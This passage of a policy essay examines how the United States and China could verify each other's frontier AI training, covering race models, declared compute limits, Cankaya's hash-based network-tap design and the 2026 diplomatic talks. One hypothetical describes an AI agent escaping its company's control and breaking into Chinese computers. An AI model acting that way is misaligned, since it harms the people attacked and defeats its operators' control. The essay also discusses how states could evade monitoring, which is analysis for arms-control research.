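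The analysis then adds a fixed lag before each firm's new models are released, during which its rival cannot see them. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during this lag, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races as soon as it finds out. In the middle range of risk, pacing can therefore last only if the lag is short enough. If racing carries too little risk, pacing fails however short the lag is, but if the risk is high enough, pacing can last whatever the lag. Mutual racing remains a possible outcome in every case.

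As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 10% a year. The discount rate is 30%. The longest lag at which pacing can last then depends on the annual rate of disaster once technology is ahead of safety.

| Annual rate of disaster | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
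|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 7% | About 2 years |
| 8% | About 3½ years |
| 10% or more | Any |

In late 2026, Anthropic's best internal AI system was roughly two months of progress ahead of its public one. Nobody has measured the values needed to tell whether such a lag is short enough. The race model also assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody before its release, but a real company can use an internal system to speed up its research. Hidden progress is therefore probably more dangerous than the race model implies.

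Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators work inside them and report their progress. In the model, both firms have the same lag. If the lags differed, each side's temptation to cheat would depend mostly on how long its own progress stayed hidden, so whether pacing lasted would probably depend on the more secretive side. If so, the United States could not secure a slowdown just by opening its own laboratories. It would also need to see into China's, which again raises the problem that inspections can reveal targets as well as compliance.

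### One state watching another

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) includes unequal observation in its basic model. One state may try to build nuclear weapons, and the other gets imperfect information about its efforts and progress. If they reach no deal, the observer waits until the weapons seem imminent and then attacks. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the observer finds out. The result can be a surprise acquisition of the bomb, a crisis over suspected progress or a preventive war based on a mistake.

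In this model, the observer tolerates a programme it knows about as long as the programme seems far from success. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. An observer of AI would therefore need to know how close its rival was to a breakthrough, which is hard to tell from chip counts.

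A short final stage makes this harder. In an invented example, an observer takes two years on average to notice that a programme has entered its final stage, and both discovery and completion come at random. If the final stage takes five years on average, the programme has a 29% chance of finishing unnoticed. If it takes six months, the chance is 80%. An observer who expected a short final stage might attack earlier, on weaker evidence.

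In the model of one-sided observation that Debs and Monteiro applied to Iraq, better detection makes preventive war less likely and reduces the share of such wars that are mistaken. Better detection may have less uniform effects in Bas and Coe's model. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports their warning that improved intelligence can discourage some would-be nuclear powers and encourage others, as can sabotage or missile defence.

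These two models fit a strong country watching a weaker one that wants a weapon the strong country already has. In AI, both the United States and China are racing, and either might attack. A government that learned it was just behind could cut corners on safety, while one that learned it was hopelessly behind might stop cutting them and turn to sabotage. In the race models, that second government counts as a success for openness because it has no way to attack.

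## A shared check on large training runs

The race models cover what rivals might do if they could see each other's progress, but the United States and China would need each other's help to see much more than they do now. Daley describes an agreement under which each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. A large run outside these rules would be a breach, but neither country would have to slow down.

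National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical body that both governments controlled would compare the records with each country's stock of chips and could ask for closer access if they did not match. The governments would agree beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

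Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and halt dangerous advances. Daley's version should be easier to accept because it only gives warning. But a country that expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance would have no reason to warn its rival, so Daley assumes that neither side expects this. This assumption also makes openness less risky, because in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model openness did the most harm when a small lead could decide the race.

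### Where to set the limit

A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Even a limit of 10²⁵ might have missed DeepSeek's V4-Pro, one of China's best models, because its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the earlier estimate. China would have had to declare it only if the agreement also counted post-training. A company could also stop a run just below the limit and start a "new" one from the half-trained model, so the limit would have to cover all the compute that had gone into a model, including its earlier versions.

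The examples below use a limit of 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of peak speed, 3,000 H100s would reach it in a little over three months, and 30,000 in about ten days.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared work is what its owner says it is, and checking that nobody is doing undeclared work. An agreement would need six steps to cover both.

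| Step | What the other side learns | What it can miss | Whose equipment it relies on | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Numbers, types and locations | Chips nobody declared | Hardly any | Yes |
| Declaring runs | Size, date and place | False or missing declarations | None | Yes |
| Recording activity | Almost nothing until it asks | Work that stays inside the cluster | Its own, plus simple parts both can inspect | No |
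| Re-running samples | Whether sampled work was as declared | Very small amounts of cheating | One computer from each side | No |
| Inspecting sites | Layout, power supply and guards | Cheating between visits | Cameras and sensors | Mostly |
| Searching for hidden sites | Whatever its agencies find | Small or scattered clusters | Its own satellites and spies | Partly |

### Counting chips and declaring runs

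Counting would rely on methods that arms controllers already use. According to a summary, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes international inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and set up cameras, much as inspectors did under the START nuclear treaties.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose China declares the serial numbers and locations of a million chips, but 10,000 of them are somewhere else. If inspectors ask to see 300 at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. The check would be worth making because 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. But it would not reveal chips that China had left off the list.

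Beijing would probably want an amnesty before listing smuggled chips, because their serial numbers could help American prosecutors trace the dealers who sold them. Washington could check China's Nvidia chips against Nvidia's sales records, but it would have no comparable records for Huawei's chips. Washington would still probably gain more than Beijing from an honest count, since outside estimates of China's total differ by millions of chips.

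Declaring runs would be even cheaper, and both governments already require some reporting from AI developers. But as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, self-reporting does not replace outside checks. A truthful declaration could also be dangerous, because a rival that had prepared sabotage along the lines of MAIM would learn from it when and where to strike.

An honest declaration would most help the country with fewer spies, because a government with a source inside the laboratory would already know about the run. If the declaration were false, only the government with the source would find out. Declarations therefore do little to narrow the monitoring gap unless both sides are honest.

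### Recording what the chips do

To test a declaration, the other side needs evidence that the company cannot change afterwards. In June 2026 Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposed a way to collect it from existing data centres. The design depends on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash. If China were hosting the equipment, the system would work like this:

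1. American devices called network taps copy all the traffic on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world.
2. The taps turn the traffic into hashes and send only those to the American side. A glass splitter in the cable gives Chinese engineers the same signal, so they can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left.
3. China keeps the traffic and lists what each part of it was, such as the answer to a customer's question.
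4. Later, the American side picks some hashes at random. China must put the matching data into a sealed room at its own data centre, which contains an American computer and a Chinese one.
5. Each computer checks the data against the hashes and repeats the original computation. The room releases a verdict only if the two computers agree.

A sender could also hide a message in the timing of a signal, or in slight changes to the light. To prevent this, China would receive each American signal on its own equipment and resend it at a different time. A second splitter would let the American side confirm that China had passed on the hashes unchanged. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) develop the recording step in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and propose taps on every cable that carries information into or out of the cluster.

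Aarne and Petrie's proposed guarantee processors would require both governments to trust a chip, or at least a pair of chips inside every device. Cankaya thinks building a chip that two rival states could both trust is close to impossible for now. Researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, leaving its layout unchanged. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, both sides must trust only optical parts, such as splitters and one-way links, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

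Cankaya's taps normally monitor only the cables that leave the cluster, but most training traffic passes between chips inside it. A secret training run could therefore add little to the recorded traffic.

Power meters could help, because the declared work should account for the electricity the chips use. Baker and colleagues include such sensors among their six layers of verification, but they list predicting a cluster's power use from its workload as an unsolved problem. A 5% error in that prediction at a site with 100,000 H100s would leave 5,000 chips unaccounted for, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two months.

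It might be easier to stop the finished model from leaving the servers. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a way to check how well an approved computation can predict what the servers send out. The better the prediction, the less other information can be hidden in the output. If the approved computation gives probability *p* to a token the servers send, that token can carry at most about −log₂ *p* bits of hidden information on average.

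Suppose a cluster sends out a million tokens a second. If the check predicts each token with 50% probability, someone could smuggle out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, in about three months. At 99%, it would take more than 17 years. Someone could still carry the model out on a disk, so this method also needs physical security.

### What the re-runs would catch

Random sampling works as well on records as on serial numbers. If China had misreported 1% of the recorded work, 300 randomly chosen re-runs would have a 95% chance of including some of it. Cankaya expects an automated system to check millions of items aday, so it would quickly detect any cheating large enough to matter.

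It would also produce false alarms. If it made a million checks a day and harmless faults spoiled one in 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms daily. A secret run that made up 1% of the cluster's work could cause 10,000 failed checks, so ordinary errors would not hide it. But a faulty software update might also cause 10,000 failures, and the inspectors would have to tell the two apart. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if states treated every bug as a violation, but would deter little if a cheat could blame a malfunction. The design requires a procedure that always ends by attributing a failure to error or malice, but does not yet include one.

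Even the alarms could leak information. If the American computer were rigged to give a different result from the Chinese one, the mismatch would itself send one bit to Washington. The two sides would have to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate.

Cankaya argues that detection need not be perfect because a state inside an agreement wants its cheating to stay secret. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, is greater than the expected gain. If the penalty were five times the value of a secret run, a detection rate a little above 20% would be enough. This reasoning works for ordinary advantages, but it is much weaker if a government thinks the run could bring lasting dominance, because it might then expect to escape any penalty.

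Timing matters for the same reason. Cankaya's system can examine old records at any time, which is useful if better software later exposes a trick. But Daley points out that if a system finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the finding is informative but too late to serve as a warning. With 30,000 H100s, a run would take ten days, so inspectors would need to check records within days.

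None of this is ready. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after a few years of serious work. Cankaya hopes to move faster by using parts already on sale, which would be installed in weeks or months and cost less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, as much as the monitored hardware. But Cankaya's paper is a working draft, and it includes a request for experts to find its mistakes. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* suggests starting with the checks on how companies run finished models, and auditing models after training until checks on training itself are ready. That would be sensible, but it would delay the checks on training, which Daley's agreement needs most.

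Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make it unnecessary to repeat a computation to check it. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a company could use one to show that it had followed the rules without giving anyone access to its data. Existing systems have handled only running or lightly adjusting models with up to about 13 billion parameters, which is far short of a full training run for a leading model.

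Recording and re-running would do more than the other steps to equalise what the two countries can see, because both would receive the same kind of evidence however good their spies were. A country with a source inside a laboratory would still have some advantage, since it would know which week's records to challenge. Choosing the records entirely at random would remove that advantage but would also waste good intelligence.

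### Inspecting the sites

To make sure that nobody has bypassed the taps, Cankaya's system would need continuous monitoring of the cables, the outer perimeter, everyone who entered the building, and the devices they touched. Sensors would check for radio or sound signals from the servers and send the other side only an alarm. Inspectors would work in mixed teams and watch one another.

Visits alone would be a poor substitute for records. If inspectors came to each site on one random day every three months, they would have about an 11% chance of arriving during a ten-day run. A run on 3,000 chips would last more than three months, so an inspector would almost certainly visit during it, but might not be able to tell it from permitted work.

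Monitoring would reveal a lot about the host country. Daley writes that a monitor could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in other arms agreements. Governments could exempt military data centres, but a country that wanted to cheat would then put its secret run in one.

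As a partial solution, Harack and colleagues suggest combining monitoring hardware in each country's data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Computers there could check confidential material, so inspectors would have less reason to enter the most sensitive buildings. The disadvantage is that secret data might have to go to the separate centre, whereas in Cankaya's system it never leaves the host's site.

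Inspections would narrow the gap between the rivals, because the side that knew less about the other's data centres would learn more from visiting them. Inspections would also make the data centres easier to bomb or sabotage, though less so for a country that already had good maps of its rival's sites.

### Searching for undeclared sites

The steps so far all deal with declared sites. Baker and colleagues also want states to confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Three thousand H100s would use about three megawatts, well below the ten megawatts at which satellites can reliably find a data centre. Even if inspectors found as many chips as the AI 2040 plan expects, China might still have about 42,000 undetected H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in a week.

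Spreading the chips out would make the search even harder. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train one model across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

Three of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' plan could help here, and all depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. States could begin using them with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. If each person who knew about a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 100 such people would have a 63% chance of exposure, while one with 20 would have an 18% chance. As AI systems take over more of the work inside laboratories, a secret project may need fewer people.

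This step favours the side with better intelligence of its own. Suppose the United States would find a hidden Chinese cluster 60% of the time, China would find a hidden American one 20% of the time, and the penalty for being caught was twice the benefit of a secret run. The agreement would deter China but not the United States. China would have good reason to refuse it, or to demand more access elsewhere to compensate.

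China could also have the advantage. An American engineer who disapproved of a secret project could talk to a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer would take a far greater risk by talking to anyone. China might therefore learn of American cheating without any spies. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but a promise of protection would be hard to enforce inside China.

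### Three inspections or seven

Technical progress may not be enough to produce an agreement. Daley's main example is the test-ban dispute of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept, rather than taking it from seismologists. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

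A hypothetical example shows why science could not settle the choice between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose seismographs recorded 100 tremors a year that could have been earthquakes or explosions, and inspectors investigated some at random. Three visits would have a 3% chance of catching a single secret test, and seven visits a 7% chance. If there were ten secret tests, the chances of catching at least one would be 27% and 53%. Seven visits are clearly better, but a government that demanded certainty would reject both numbers. A state with better seismographs could also pick the more suspicious tremors to investigate and so learn more from each visit.

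Daley argues that in AI these difficulties would make one another worse. A country that feared spying would restrict what inspectors could see, leaving more doubt about whether it was complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement would use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard would require more access, which would increase the fear of spying.

Better technology might not help, because an AI system that could pick out a forbidden run could also learn more from harmless data. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory ran its experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing was. The host would also have to consider what future systems could extract from data its rival had already stored.

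Some of the opponents' doubts would be real. In the test-ban debates, experts worried that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method worked in principle, but its usefulness depended on the geology, the cost of construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that all of these would favour a country that cheated, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught. Daley, who draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects the same argument over how large a hidden training run an agreement must be able to detect.

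Daley suggests several remedies. Monitoring should have what Daley calls "filterability", meaning that equipment separates the answer about compliance from everything else and the host can check what the other side collected and kept. Independent teams should test ways of cheating under agreed assumptions, disclose who paid them, and publish how uncertain their results are. A panel that both sides trusted could handle the most sensitive tests, so that nobody had to publish instructions for evasion. A country that broke the rules could face closer inspection at first and lose access to markets later.

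Cankaya's design partly achieves filterability. The American side would hold only hashes, and the data would stay in China, so a more powerful AI system in 2030 could extract very little from the American archive. It could still learn something from the number of hashes, which would rise and fall with the traffic. The guards and visits would reveal more, because what an inspector remembers from the site, such as the location of a power line, can't be filtered out.

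Daley also wants the two countries to test equipment together before they negotiate. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing methods later used in the system for verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. This precedent counts somewhat against the more pessimistic part of Daley's argument, because better instruments and shared tests made agreement easier. The 1963 dispute shows that doubt and fear of spying can block a treaty, but not that improved monitoring makes doubt and fear worse. Daley says the remedies could slow the cycle of escalation, but that some leakage is unavoidable.

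### When compute becomes a poor guide

A limit on compute also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations would need about 3.7 × 10²³, which roughly 110 H100s could perform in three months. An agreement would not cover such a model unless its limit were lowered, which would mean monitoring ordinary companies and universities.

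Reasoning models add to the problem because they can gain new abilities by working longer on each question, without a new training run. A country could truthfully declare every training run and still surprise its rival by running an existing model on far more chips. Cankaya doubts that totals such as the compute used in training would be enough to catch secret development, and wants records detailed enough to identify each computation.

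Even so, a compute limit would stay useful for a while. Better algorithms also make the largest runs more productive, so those runs would probably still produce most of the strongest models, and each country would receive notice of them. The agreement would provide much less warning of a country catching up cheaply, as DeepSeek did. Daley defends compute as a measure for the near term because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But the governments would have to revise the limit regularly, and each time they would argue again about what they could verify.

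### What the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not announced any monitoring.

The dialogue grew out of the presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks it among the summit's most important results, but warns that rivalry over chips and military uses leaves such talks vulnerable to concerns about access and verification. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive and presents them as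 part of trade talks.

Xi Jinping then visited Washington. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), citing China's account, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But on 25 and 26 September both governments published statements confirming the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

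*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese statements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. This may be only a matter of taste, but a treaty that covered "superintelligence" in one language and all AI in the other would be hard to enforce. The timing of the next exchange also differs, from "by November 2026" in the White House statement to "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

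In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

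Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) said the two sides would draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

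Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said the agreement covered only "major" military actions and operations, which would exclude many others. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. The agreement would also be much harder to verify than a limit on training, because an inspector would need to know how commanders made decisions inside a military headquarters.

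Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks.

The incident channel could still prevent some false alarms. If an American company lost control of an AI agent that then broke into Chinese computers, an early warning might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that had ordered the attack might say the same thing. Each side also chooses what to report, so the channel does not reveal secret training runs. The governments could use it to notify each other before large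 runs, which would need no new equipment, but they have announced no plan to do so.

Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. On 24 November, American, Chinese and other scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), on how to turn AI safety goals into specific claims that the two countries could check. They discuss verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, say that the methods vary in maturity, and call for research that both countries can trust. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has recommended that Washington use the official dialogue to prepare verification measures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
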